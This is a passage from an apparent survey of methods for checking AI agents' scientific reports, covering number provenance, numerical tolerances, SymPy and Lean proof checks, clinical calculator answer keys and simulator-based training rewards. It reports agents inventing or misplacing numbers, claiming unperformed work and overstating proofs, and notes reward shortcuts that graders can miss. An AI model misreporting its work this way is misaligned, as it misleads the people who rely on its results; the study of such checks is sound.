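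Neither method flagged any of the 20 tables in which some rows had swapped target values, such as concrete strength. Each value is still valid and the column's average is unchanged, so a judge has to check how the columns relate across many rows. The model did this poorly, and it also missed all 20 tables with duplicate rows. Another model in the study, Claude Haiku 4.5, flagged 67 of the 140 clean tables. In at least 48 of those cases, its output contradicted the file, for example on the number of rows.

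### Required files

CrossAudit's checks for scientific work also require a list of every input that a result depends on, and test whether each file exists and comes from an exact version. A lot of work would fail this simple check. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, collected 188 research projects by AI agents, each supposed to contain a report, code and results. The data or the trained model was unavailable in 79 projects, ten had no code and three had no report. Shen and colleagues classified these 92 projects as unverifiable rather than inconsistent.

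A file can also exist without containing what it should. One project reported an image-quality score of 32.24, but Shen and colleagues' auditing system got 30.66. The file that should have held a trained model contained a web page, probably from a failed download, so the system could run only the last stage of the experiment. It recorded the result as "blocked" instead of "mismatched". A judge who checked only that the file existed and then compared the scores would have wrongly counted the difference against the report.

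### Linking a number to its file

The link from a file to a reported number is easy to lose, even when every file is in place. Penkov and Shen traced 26 values that people had typed into the laboratory notebook. Thirteen matched what the notebook's software extracted from the attached files, four differed, and nine had no extracted value to compare with. One hardness value was stored as 14.1 gigapascals, but rereading the file gave 8.97. The notebook could not show whether someone had changed the file, the software had changed, or the analyst had used different measurements from the same file.

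Penkov and Shen redesigned the notebook so that each value has its own record of the source file, the name and version of the program that read it, and any choice the analyst made. To measure the thickness of one coating, the analyst marks two rectangles on a map of the surface. Other placements gave thicknesses from 230 to 770 nanometres, so the record includes the rectangles' coordinates. It also includes a hash, a short code computed from the source file's contents, which almost certainly changes if anyone edits the file.

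For a calculated value, the notebook stores the formula and the inputs. One example is a wear rate, K = A/(2FN), where A is the cross-section of the worn track, F is the load and N is the number of back-and-forth cycles. With A = 0.00598 mm², F = 9.81 newtons and N = 1,000, K is about 3.05 × 10⁻⁷ mm³ per newton-millimetre. A program can later repeat every extraction and calculation and flag any value that has changed. In two trial studies that AI agents recorded, all 46 values passed this test. A separate script that didn't use the notebook's file readers reproduced 44 of them closely and the other two to within about 10%. The system's developers ran these small trials, and the agents were following written instructions to use the system.

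Some numbers in a paper come from sources other than its results files. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a statistical paper, sorts its numbers by origin. A script prints the main results from saved output. The rest are sums and counts derived from those results, constants set in the analysis code, and figures quoted from other work. A table published with the code gives the source field and rounding rule for each number.

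Without a record linking each number to its source, a report can include a number that no run produced. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that removed half of the connections in a small neural network and reported that the network then used about 596 picojoules of energy. The results file listed 1191.4 picojoules, the same as before the removal. The agent had halved the figure while writing, assuming that the hardware would skip the missing connections. Comparing the report with the results file is enough to expose this discrepancy.

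### Real numbers from the wrong run

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine AI agents each write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers and required every number to trace to an entry in the agent's logs. A model judge failed 114 of the 135 submissions on integrity, though a second judge was more lenient on a sample of them. The most common reasons for failure were claims of work the agent had never done and numbers that contradicted its own records.

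Alfaqeeh and colleagues, whose warning about statcheck and GRIM came up earlier, used these submissions to find out whether the agents were inventing numbers or misplacing real ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand:

| Label | Numbers |
|---|---:|
| Traceable: a results file gives this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source: the value occurs only for another experiment, metric or run | 47 |
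| Not found in the available files | 6 |
| Not a result, for example a setting | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) did exist in the agent's files. After correcting for how the researchers chose the sample, the share was 81%. One paper gave 0.045 as the error of its proposed method, but the value was a standard deviation from a different experiment. Another reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as its own method's score. A third reported an overhead factor of 1.57, a number that appears in the files only as the time in seconds that one step took.

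The last match looks like a coincidence, and coincidences make the four-in-five figure harder to interpret. When the researchers altered the last digits of real numbers from the papers, about 88% of the altered values still matched something in the agent's files, because a long run produces thousands of numbers. An invented number would therefore usually have been labelled "wrong source" too. The recurring errors, such as reporting a standard deviation in place of an average or a single run in place of the average over several, are better evidence that agents mostly put real results in the wrong place. The six numbers that nobody could find were not necessarily invented either. Some came from earlier publications, and the agent seems to have calculated others while writing without saving the calculations.

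Searching the files for the reported value is a poor check because the files contain so many numbers. It accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample.

### Matching numbers by their context

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also tests whether the words around a number fit the source. It works without a language model, in four steps:

1. It takes each number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent from the paper, along with the surrounding text. For a number in a table, it uses the row label, column heading and caption.
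2. It searches the agent's results files for values that round to that number. It ignores the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes, since a number there doesn't show that an experiment produced it.
3. It scores each match by how many words the paper's context shares with the label and file path of the stored value.
4. It repeats the scoring with slightly different numbers, called decoys, to see whether the match could be luck.

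The score in the third step is |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|), where C is the set of words around the number in the paper and E is the set of words attached to the stored value. The checker requires a score of at least 0.12. If C has ten words, E has six, and they share three, they contain 13 different words in total and the score is 3/(√13 × √10), or about 0.26. If they shared only one word, the score would be about 0.08, which is too low.

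The ten decoys differ from the reported number by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in the last decimal place, in both directions. For 0.4583, they range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The real number has to score higher than all ten, because a match is weak evidence if a wrong value fits the context equally well.

One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 in a results file under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits". The match scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, and the checker certified the number. Another paper gave 0.1000 as an experimental result. That value occurred 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify the number. Human labels matched both decisions.

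The checker certified 85 of the labelled numbers, and 78 of them (92%) were traceable. Most of this result comes from the context score, which on its own certified 103 numbers, 95 of them traceable (also 92%). But the context score alone also accepted 18.9% of a further set of deliberately altered values, and adding the decoy test reduced that to 1.3%. The decoy test therefore leaves some traceable numbers uncertified and protects mainly against invented numbers, which were rare in the sample but would be the most serious kind of error.

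On fresh submissions, the checker certified only an estimated 23% of the reported results. Treating the rest as false would be a mistake, because 80 of the 126 labelled results that it did not certify were traceable. A judge who rejected all 126 would discard those 80 supported numbers to catch 46 unsupported ones. The checker missed many of the supported results because a sentence contained several numbers, which diluted the word overlap, or because a log line with a vague label scored higher than the correct entry.

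A language model recognises more of the traceable numbers than the checker does, but it also accepts more unsupported ones. Given the same evidence as the human annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 95% of the traceable numbers and accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. Among the labelled numbers not used in tuning, the model and the checker both accepted the same 52, and 51 of those were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using the model to sort the rest for human review.

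The researchers also ran the checker on 99 of the 135 submissions. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra and 63% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. Some of this gap may come from how clearly the agents label their files. The checker normally finds only about a third of traceable numbers, so it could not have certified 76% of Astra's unless they were unusually easy to match. The benchmark's judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's integrity highly, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge applied only two or three traceability criteria to each submission, so the researchers hypothesize that it checked mostly headline results.

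Agents could avoid much of the problem by using a program to insert values from the results files into the paper instead of retyping them. Each number could then be traced to its entry in those files, although the program could still insert the wrong entry.

### Errors that agree with each other

CrossAudit requires a report to give the source of each number by naming a file and quoting the relevant passage. A program then compares the number with that passage. Dong tested this on 74 small reports, each with a program, its inputs, a log of the run and a results file. Every report had a clean version and a faulty one.

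In 49 of the faulty versions, the report, the results file and the log did not match. For example, a number had the wrong sign, came from another test case or had two digits swapped. The source checks caught all 49 and flagged no clean report. In the other 25, Dong wrote the same wrong value in all three documents, either 1,000 times too large or 5% off. The source checks caught none of these because all three matched.

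The model reader flagged 23 of the 25 flawed reports. It had a sound reason for 21 of those flags, usually that it had worked out the correct answer from the code. For example, one report gave 1,000 for a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and the model calculated that it should be 1. For the other two flags, the model's own calculations were wrong. The model also flagged 12 of the 74 reports that were meant to be clean, and in eight of them it had found a real defect that Dong had not intended, such as a false statement about where the inputs were stored. The programs were small enough to work through by hand, so the model might do much worse on a large analysis.

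The 49 out of 49 result is also limited because the planted errors all made documents disagree with each other. The numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found often matched a real entry for the wrong experiment. If a report quoted that entry accurately as its source, comparing the number with the quotation would not reveal the error.

Rerunning the program exposes errors copied into every document, and it caught 70 of Dong's 74 faulty reports. It doesn't show whether the report describes the program correctly. Of the projects that Shen and colleagues audited, 33 reproduced their reported scores, but in eight of those the code didn't match the report, for example because it used a different method.

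### A tolerance too large for small numbers

The four faults that re-execution missed all involved results close to zero. Dong's program compared the numbers using the default settings of NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work. According to NumPy's documentation, these settings treat a reported value a as equal to a reference value b if

|a − b| ≤ 0.00000001 + 0.00001 × |b|.

The first term on the right is an absolute tolerance, which is the same for every number, and the second is a relative tolerance. Suppose the true result is 2 × 10⁻¹² and a report gives 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is 1,000 times too large. The wrong value passes because the difference is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and the allowed difference is just over 10⁻⁸, about five times as much.

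Very small numbers are common in laboratory records. One coating in Penkov and Shen's trials consisted of repeated pairs of layers. Each pair was 4.94 nanometres thick, and the cobalt layer within it was 2.08 nanometres thick. The notebook stores both thicknesses in metres, as 0.00000000494 and 0.00000000208, and a NumPy comparison with default settings would treat them as equal. If the notebook stored them in nanometres, they would differ by 2.86, and the comparison would correctly treat them as different.

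Setting the absolute tolerance to zero fixes both examples, but a correct program can then fail when the true value is exactly zero. The allowed difference is also zero in that case, so even a rounding error of 0.00000000000000001 counts as a mistake. Two of the four results that Dong's program missed were zeros with rounding errors like this. Multiplying them by 1,000 made no practical difference, so passing them did no harm. According to the documentation, the default is unsuitable for numbers much smaller than one, and users should choose a value for the case at hand. For the coating, that might be a hundredth of a nanometre, or 0.00000000001 metres.

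## Checking derivations with computer algebra

Many reports contain formulas as well as numbers. For example, an engineer may derive a formula for how far a beam bends under a load, and a judge may have no correct formula to compare it with. The judge can still check the derivation, because each step usually equates two expressions, and a computer algebra system such as SymPy can test whether they are equal.

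### Testing a single step

Suppose a beam is fixed to a wall at one end and carries a load P at the other. Beam theory gives the equation w″ = P(L − x)/(EI), where w is the deflection at distance x from the wall, w″ is its second derivative, L is the beam's length and EI is its stiffness. An author integrates this twice and gets w = Px²(3L − x)/(6EI). To check the result, a program differentiates it twice and subtracts P(L − x)/(EI). The difference simplifies to zero, so the formula satisfies the equation. If the author had written 3L + x by mistake, the difference would have been 2Px/(EI). The program also has to test whether w and its slope are zero at the wall, because adding a constant to w would leave w″ unchanged.

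The judge must also tell the program what values the variables can take. The step √(x²) = x is correct if x is a length, but wrong if x can be negative, since √((−1)²) is 1. SymPy leaves √(x²) unchanged by default, and simplifies it to x if the user declares x positive. Reports often don't state such assumptions, so whoever writes the check has to infer them from the context.

A program can decide whether two polynomials are equal by multiplying everything out and collecting the terms. But in 1968 Daniel Richardson proved that no program can decide equality for all formulas, even if they contain only one variable, a few constants and functions such as sine, the exponential and the absolute value. The proof uses the fact that sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number. This lets a formula encode whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers, which no program can decide for every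 equation. So two such formulas may be equal even if a program fails to simplify their difference to zero.

The usual fallback is to put numbers into both sides and compare the results. One clear disagreement refutes a step. For example, (a + b)² = a² + b² fails at a = b = 1, where the left side is 4 and the right side is 2. Agreement is weaker evidence. The step √(x²) = x passes at every positive sample but fails at −1. Polynomials are again an exception, since two polynomials of degree d or less must be identical if they agree at d + 1 different points.

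*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a checker that compares numerical values in this way. It reports that a step holds, that it fails, that the program cannot evaluate it, or that the check timed out. "Holds" means only that the values agreed. A step that contains an undefined function cannot be evaluated, and one with a difficult integral may time out. Neither outcome is evidence against the step, as with other checks that return no verdict.

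### Comparing final formulas

If a judge has a reference answer, the quickest check is to ignore the steps and compare the final formulas. Equivalent formulas may look quite different. For example, when a photon of energy E bounces off an electron, one solver may write its new frequency as 1/(ħ/E + ħ(1 − cos θ)/(mc²)) and another as Emc²/(ħ(mc² + E(1 − cos θ))).

Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, asked language models to write each final answer as a short Python function. A program ran that function and the reference function on the same inputs and compared the outputs. The benchmark had 57 problems, from undergraduate exercises to steps from research papers, and the best models in early 2025 solved about 15% of the research problems.

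This method needs answers that a program can turn into numbers. A curved spacetime has infinitely many correct formulas, one for each choice of coordinates, and equations between tensors (arrays of quantities that physicists use to describe fields) can also take many equivalent forms. Chung and colleagues left out problems with these kinds of final answers. They also had GPT-4o grade whole solutions against an expert's, but nearly a fifth of the solutions it gave an A failed the numerical check. Often the model could not tell whether two complicated expressions were equivalent.

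*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (Woodward, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of check to thousands of problems about the quantum theory of particles and fields. The grader usually tries five inputs and requires the outputs to match to within 0.000001. It stops any program that runs for more than ten seconds. Training a small model on the check's results raised its accuracy by just under six percentage points on each of three sets of human-written problems.

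The grader crashed in 91 of 140,058 graded attempts, or 0.065%. This count would miss a reference formula that runs but is wrong. The tolerance is also absolute, so it has the weakness described earlier for very small numbers.

Most of the trouble came from specifying the problems. Physicists use two opposite sign conventions for distances in spacetime, and switching between them can change the sign of a correct answer. Each problem therefore has to state its conventions, but some of these statements gave away part of the solution. When Woodward and colleagues corrected them, one model's score fell from about 60 to 54. Randomly sampled inputs were also often physically impossible, and two correct programs may behave differently on such inputs, so the researchers tested only physically meaningful ones.

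Other graders compare the formulas symbolically. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, wrote 75 problems in quantum field theory, each with an exact formula as its answer. SymPy tries to match the model's answer to the reference first. If it finds no match, a language model, Claude Opus 5, decides. (Using such a fallback as a training reward raises separate problems.) These are the results for four of the 39 models they tested:

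| Model | Accepted by SymPy | Accepted by SymPy or the judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.3% | 98.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.3% | 85.3% |

SymPy alone would have failed 24 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 75 answers, all of which the judge accepted. It would have ranked that model below Claude Opus 4.6, which got 11 more problems wrong. A ranking based only on SymPy therefore depends heavily on how each model writes its formulas. The judge seems reliable for this narrow task, since it agreed with human experts on 98% of a sample of 60 answers.

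*CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives partial credit. It uses SymPy to put the submitted and correct formulas into a standard form, then counts the changes needed to turn one into the other. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with experts' ratings. They can help a teacher see how close a student came, but a formula with one wrong sign may earn most of the credit and still be useless to an engineer.

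A correct final formula doesn't prove that the derivation is correct. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find the central charge c of a theory, which depends on a parameter λ. One line of its derivation amounts to c/2 = λ² + (λ − 1)² − 2λ(λ − 1). The right-hand side simplifies to 1, so c would be 2 whatever the value of λ. On the next line, the model gives the correct answer, −12λ² + 12λ − 2, and says that many references confirm it. It had probably remembered the result. SymPy could have found the gap by comparing the two lines. Liu and colleagues estimate that 7.2% of correct answers had a derivation that didn't support them, but this figure is rough because the judgments came from a model that matched experts on just 73% of the sample.

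### Checking every step

Early attempts to check each step went badly. Chung and colleagues told models to break their calculations into small steps and check each one with SymPy. This caught a few mistakes on easy problems, but more often it disrupted the models' reasoning and made the results worse. On hard problems, the models struggled to find steps that SymPy could check.

SymPy could handle the algebra, but the models had difficulty recognising which steps to give it. One calculation required finding the largest real term of an expression when k is small. The models assumed this term would be proportional to k², but the k² terms cancel and the answer is proportional to k⁴. When the researchers explicitly asked for SymPy code, models could produce a program that got this right.

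Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving*, used a separate program to check solutions to math problems. A language model rewrites each solution as a series of conclusions, each with the premises it depends on. A second model then checks whether each conclusion follows, using SymPy for algebra and Z3 for logical constraints. On school competition problems, this system correctly judged 92% to 96% of solutions, compared with 88% to 91% for a model without tools. But accepting every solution would have scored 79% to 90%, because that share of them was correct.

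A few months after the first TPBench experiments, much of the same team built a better step checker. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, had a model attempt each problem 50 times and removed attempts with equivalent answers. A grading agent then divided each remaining solution into about eight steps. For 83% of the steps it wrote and ran a SymPy script, and it read the rest. It graded each solution several times as right or wrong, and the system chose the one with the highest average. The table shows how many problems each method of choosing got right:

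| Method | Gemini 2.5 Pro, research level (11) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, graduate level (14) | Gemini 2.0 Flash, graduate level (14) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model grader without SymPy | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Most common answer | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| Step grader with SymPy | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Problems with at least one right attempt | 7 | 12 | 12 |

The step grader got close to the best possible result on the research problems, but it beat picking the most common answer by only two problems on that set and lost to it by one on the graduate problems. Some of the benefit may have come from reading the solution step by step, which the plain grader didn't have to do. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that both parts contributed.

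SymPy caught errors that are easy to miss by eye. In a cosmology problem, the grader recomputed an integral and found that the solution was off by a factor of σ, which measures the spread of a distribution. SymPy worked for ordinary algebra, derivatives and standard integrals, only partly for approximations and limits, and not at all for general tensor calculations. The grader sometimes marked down correct steps because it couldn't verify them.

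It also accepted wrong solutions. In 31% of the problems, two or more different answers tied for the top score, though at most one could be right. A wrong solution can pass when every calculation in it is correct but the solver set up the wrong problem, or when the grading agent writes a script that repeats the solver's mistake.

Elimelech and colleagues' checker avoids the second problem because no language model writes the test. It picks out each equation as the model finishes writing it and splits a chain such as a = b = c into two claims. It skips definitions and equations whose two sides contain different variables, such as x² + 2x + 1 = 0, because these are usually conditions to solve. If a claim fails, the checker discards whatever the model has written after it and inserts a short note giving the two values that don't match. The model then has to find and fix the mistake itself.

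The researchers tested this method on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, with five attempts at each. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B, and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B, although the last gain is little more than the variation between runs. Each check took about 25 milliseconds, and answers became 6% to 7% longer. Almost all the improvement was in answers where the checker had found something.

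The checker flagged a step in 22% to 72% of wrong answers, depending on the model. It missed the rest because the mistake was in words, in the choice of method or in an equation that the program couldn't evaluate. When it flagged a wrong answer, the model then reached the right one 21% to 51% of the time.

Elimelech and colleagues don't report how often the flagged steps were correct, but their figures allow a rough estimate. For Qwen3-30B, the checker flagged more than half of the answers, although only 38% of the model's unaided answers were wrong. At least 15% of its unaided answers therefore contained a flagged step but still ended correctly. In some of these, the model probably noticed and fixed its own mistake. Others may be false alarms, because the checker tests each equation without taking the problem into account. If x is positive in the problem and the model writes √(4x²) = 2x,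 the checker could test a negative value of x and reject a correct step.

### Checking whole proofs

Even if its equations are correct, a proof fails unless each conclusion follows from the stated conditions and those conditions cover every case in the theorem. Lean, the proof checker introduced earlier, can test this, but someone first has to translate the proof into its language. In 2025, Zhou and Zhang used a language model to translate solutions for Coq, a similar proof checker. This method gave the correct verdict on fewer than 7% of the solutions.

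By October 2026, AI agents could do the translation for research papers. She and Wang (2026), in *KAPPA*, describe a system that checks the proofs in statistics papers with Claude models and Lean. For each numbered result in a paper, it works as follows:

1. One agent writes the statement in Lean and lists the steps of the paper's own proof.
2. A second agent compares this with the printed text, and the system records a fingerprint of the statement so that nobody can change it unnoticed.
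3. A third agent proves the steps one by one. It has to follow the paper's route, even if it can see an easier one.
4. If a step doesn't go through, another agent looks for a counterexample, and a reviewer has to confirm the problem.
5. An auditor recompiles the proof and checks which assumptions it used.

The system then gives one of four verdicts: proved, proved on condition that certain named assumptions hold, problem found, or unfinished.

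One of the test papers contained a deliberately false lemma, which stated that the sample variance of n numbers is never larger than the average of their squares. The numbers 1 and −1 are a counterexample, which Lean confirmed. The average of their squares is 1. Their mean is 0, so their sample variance is (1 + 1)/(2 − 1) = 2. The lemma's proof wrongly divided by n, where the definition of sample variance divides by n − 1.

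She and Wang also ran KAPPA on uncorrected versions of three published papers, and it found the error that the authors later corrected in each. One paper claimed that the average of a quantity could never exceed 1, and KAPPA constructed a coin-toss example where the average is 1.25. Another used an inequality in the wrong direction, although its theorem was true. The third, on a sampling method called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, presented a result as a direct consequence of an earlier theorem. KAPPA proved that one of the theorem's conditions fails when a parameter β is between 2 and about 2.585, so the argument doesn't cover that range.

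The first two corrections may have been in the models' training data, but the authors posted the third in September 2026, after that data ended. The third is therefore the cleanest test, although She and Wang had limited the check to the results around the known error. KAPPA also found nine problems that none of the corrections mention, and She and Wang confirmed all nine by hand. Most were missing conditions in unusual cases, but two were theorems that are false as printed.

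A first check of a paper cost $10 to $65 and took one to three hours. Asking one agent to check the paper with Lean is cheaper. When She and Wang did this with Claude Opus 5.5, the agent also found the three published errors. It judged 20 of the 23 results correctly, while KAPPA judged all 23 correctly. But six of the agent's verdicts either lacked evidence in Lean or depended on something it hadn't disclosed. For example, it reported a theorem as proved when its Lean file covered only one of the two cases.

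KAPPA's verdicts depend on the agents translating each statement faithfully, so its reports include the main statements for a person to compare with the paper. The trials covered 42 results in seven papers, too few to estimate an error rate.

### Approximations and premises

Most derivations in physics and engineering include an approximation. A pendulum of length L obeys the equation θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ, where θ is its angle from the vertical in radians and g is the acceleration due to gravity. This equation is hard to solve, so textbooks replace sin θ with θ. The solution is then θ = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t), where θ₀ is the starting angle, and the period is 2π√(L/g), or about 2.01 seconds for a pendulum one metre long.

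SymPy can confirm everything after the replacement by differentiating the solution twice, checking that it satisfies the simplified equation, and confirming the period. But these checks pass whether the pendulum starts at 5° or 60°, because the starting angle cancels out. At 60° the true period is 2.15 seconds, about 7% longer than the simple formula gives. A clock designed with that formula would lose more than an hour and a half a day if its pendulum swung that widely.

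Checking sin θ = θ as an equation doesn't show whether the approximation is accurate enough for a given pendulum. The equation fails at 60°, where θ is 1.047 and sin θ is 0.866, but with a strict tolerance it also fails at 5°, where the approximation is excellent. So this check rejects the step for every pendulum. The checks on the later steps don't help either, because they accept the result for every pendulum.

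A program can check the small-angle approximation if the report states how accurate it should be and over what range. For example, a program can confirm that θ is within 1% of sin θ for angles up to 13°. A numerical solver can also calculate the true period for comparison with the approximate one. Someone still has to decide whether a 7% error is acceptable for the pendulum's use, such as in a clock or a playground swing.

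Language models sometimes use an approximation outside the range where it is valid. Chung and colleagues asked models for an approximation to an integral that would be accurate for every b between 0 and 1. The models derived a formula that assumed b was much smaller than 1, then substituted b = 1 to fix a constant. SymPy would not have caught the mistake, because substituting 1 into a polynomial is valid algebra. Wang and colleagues list misuse of approximations as a separate type of error in their physics benchmark.

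The beam formula at the start of this section also rests on an approximation. The exact equation for bending divides w″ by (1 + s²)^(3/2), where s is the slope of the beam, and engineers leave this factor out because the slope is usually small. The factor changes the result by 1.5% at a slope of 0.1, but by 40% at a slope of 0.5. The check on the formula passes in both cases, so a judge also needs to know how far the real beam will bend.

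## Simulators and scientific calculators as sources of the right answer

To find out how far a beam bends, a judge needs a number that can't be worked out from the report's own algebra. Another program can often provide that number, but how much to trust it depends on what supports it.

An exact calculator applies a definition. It can convert 5 miles to 8.04672 kilometres, or add up atomic weights to find that a mole of glucose (C₆H₁₂O₆) weighs about 180.16 grams. A numerical solver applies equations that scientists accept, but it works in small steps and makes a small error in each. A learned predictor extrapolates from patterns in past experiments, so we can only find out how often it is wrong by comparing its predictions with more experiments.

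### Clinical calculators

Doctors use standard formulas and point systems to estimate things like kidney function or the severity of pneumonia. The benchmark *MedCalc-Bench* (2024) uses 55 of these calculators as an answer key. A language model reads a patient's notes and works out an answer, which must be within 5% of the calculator's result for formulas and match it exactly for point systems. A wrong answer may come from using the wrong formula, taking the wrong values from the notes or making an arithmetic error, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which.

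A calculator's arithmetic is exact, but its code can contain mistakes. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, compared all 55 programs with their clinical sources and found more than 20 errors, including two that can make the answer key wrong without raising an error message. The program for the Child–Pugh score, which is used for liver disease, had the molecular weight of bilirubin mistyped as 548.66 instead of 584.66. The score gives one point for a bilirubin level below 2 milligrams per decilitre and two points for a level from 2 to 3. A laboratory result of 35 micromoles per litre converts to 2.05, but the mistyped weight gives 1.92, so the patient loses a point. In another program, the misspelling "liver_diease" meant that no patient received the points for liver disease.

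The values entered into the calculators caused more trouble. The benchmark's developers had GPT-4 extract them from the notes, and scripts then computed the scores. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, recalculate each score using web search and a code-running tool. It made five attempts at each case, and they accepted a new answer only if at least four attempts agreed. They concluded that at least 27% of the original test answers were probably wrong or impossible to compute from the notes.

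Physicians then worked through 50 cases in which the original and new answers differed strongly, and agreed with 10 of the original answers and 37 of the new ones. Both sets are probably more accurate overall, since these were the most contentious cases. To measure the effect of the errors, Ye and colleagues trained a language model twice, changing only the answer key. The version trained on the new answers scored 13.5 percentage points higher on cases that physicians had labelled.

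Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. Krohn-Grimberghe gave a mid-range model the formulas, which raised its accuracy from 52% to about 82%. The stronger GPT-5.2 then correctly answered 140 of the 198 questions that the first model still got wrong. Of the other 58, 19 seemed to be due to errors in the benchmark and 10 were ambiguous, so only half were probably the model's mistakes.

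### A reward from numerical solutions

Partial differential equations describe how quantities such as temperature or pressure change across space and time. Most cannot be solved with an exact formula, so engineers write programs that approximate the solution. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues, 2026), language models learned to write these programs. During training, a checker ran each program on problems with varied starting conditions and compared its output with a hidden reference solution.

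Two programs can both run properly and differ in accuracy by orders of magnitude, so the reward is a sliding scale:

R = V × exp(−E/0.05) × exp(−M/2)

V is 1 if the program runs and returns finite numbers in the right format, and 0 otherwise. E, the solution error, is the overall difference between the program's solution and the reference, divided by the overall size of the reference. M is the equation mismatch. The checker substitutes the program's solution into the equation and measures what is left over, called the residual. The reference also has a residual because it is an approximation too, so M is the difference between the two residuals divided by the reference's residual.

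Suppose a program's solution error is 0.02, its leftover is 0.015, and the reference's leftover is 0.010. The mismatch M is then 0.5, and the reward is exp(−0.4) × exp(−0.25) = 0.67 × 0.78, or about 0.52. With a solution error of 0.10 and the same mismatch, the reward would be about 0.11. A program that crashes gets a reward of 0.

Each exponential factor works like a tolerance without a sharp cutoff. If the checker drew its tolerance at random from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05, a solution with error E would pass with probability exp(−E/0.05). An error of 0.05 would pass 37% of the time. This suits problems where nobody can say exactly how large an error is acceptable.

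The solution error affects the reward much more than the equation mismatch does. Some equations hold exactly when the answer is zero everywhere, so a program could return zeros and leave no residual. M would then be 1, which only cuts the reward to 61%. But the solution error would also be 1, and its term, exp(−20), is about two billionths.

Cai and colleagues tested the value of the sliding scale on a model with 7 billion parameters, counting a program as successful if its solution error was at most 1%. These are the results on the eight types of equation used in training:

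| Reward | One program succeeds | At least one of eight succeeds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Valid execution only | 58% | 76% |
| Valid execution and solution error | 71% | 84% |

These gains, which the paper reports as 8 to 13 points, are based on only 64 programs for each version of the model, eight for each type of equation.

This comparison leaves out the equation-mismatch factor in the reward. In the paper's main results, which apparently use the complete reward, the same model scored 68% and 83%, so the factor made no visible difference. It may help with unfamiliar equations. On ten equation types absent from training, at least one of eight programs succeeded 57% of the time in the main results, compared with 33% without the mismatch factor and 21% when the reward measured only valid execution. But the 57% comes from a different part of the paper than the other two figures, and Cai and colleagues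 don't test the mismatch factor on its own.

### Exam questions from a physics simulator

A checker can give this reward only for problems that already have a reference solution. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues, 2026) avoids the shortage of solved problems by generating questions from simulations. Its system, Sim2Reason, builds random scenes from parts such as blocks, pulleys and springs, runs them in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and records the motion and forces. It then writes a question about each recording, such as how fast block A is moving after three seconds. During training, a model earns a reward if its answer is within 5% of the recorded value.

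The simulator can simulate a scene correctly and still give the wrong answer to the question. If a block hits a pulley and the question doesn't mention the collision, the speed recorded afterward doesn't match the motion the question describes. Sim2Reason therefore cuts off each recording at the first sudden jump in acceleration.

It also removes questions that a model can answer correctly by bad reasoning. For example, if a block sits on a movable wedge, a weak model may treat the two as a single object and happen to get the right number. To find such questions, the system simulates the scene again with one part missing or one joint glued together. If the answer stays the same, it discards the question. This removes about 15% of the questions, and it made a large difference to the smallest model, which has 3 billion parameters. The table shows its accuracy on 77 mechanics questions from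 the International Physics Olympiad after different kinds of training:

| Training questions | Olympiad accuracy |
|---|---:|
| None | 5.7% |
| Simulator questions, unfiltered | 7.1% |
| 17,000 mathematics problems from an existing collection | 10.0% |
| Simulator questions, filtered | 13.2% |

The 5% tolerance can still let through shortcuts that cause small errors. Suppose weights of 3 and 2 kilograms hang on either side of a pulley, which is a solid disc with a mass of 0.3 kilograms. The weights accelerate at 1.90 metres per second squared. A model that ignores the pulley's mass gets 1.96, which is 3% too high, and earns the full reward.

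Across five models, training on simulator questions raised olympiad accuracy by 4.3 to 7.5 points. (The paper's abstract gives 5 to 10.) On a test of 77 questions, that is only three to six more correct answers. The largest gain was on mechanics questions in JEEBench, a benchmark based on an Indian engineering entrance exam, where a 32-billion-parameter model went from 34% to 52%. People wrote both the olympiad and JEEBench questions, so some of what the models learned carries over to problems from outside the simulator.

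### Correcting claims with a simulator

Sim2Reason can choose questions that suit its simulator, but a judge has to deal with whatever a report claims. SimulRAG, a system from Xu, Chinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *SimulRAG*, uses simulators to correct long answers about climate, influenza and city traffic. It works as follows:

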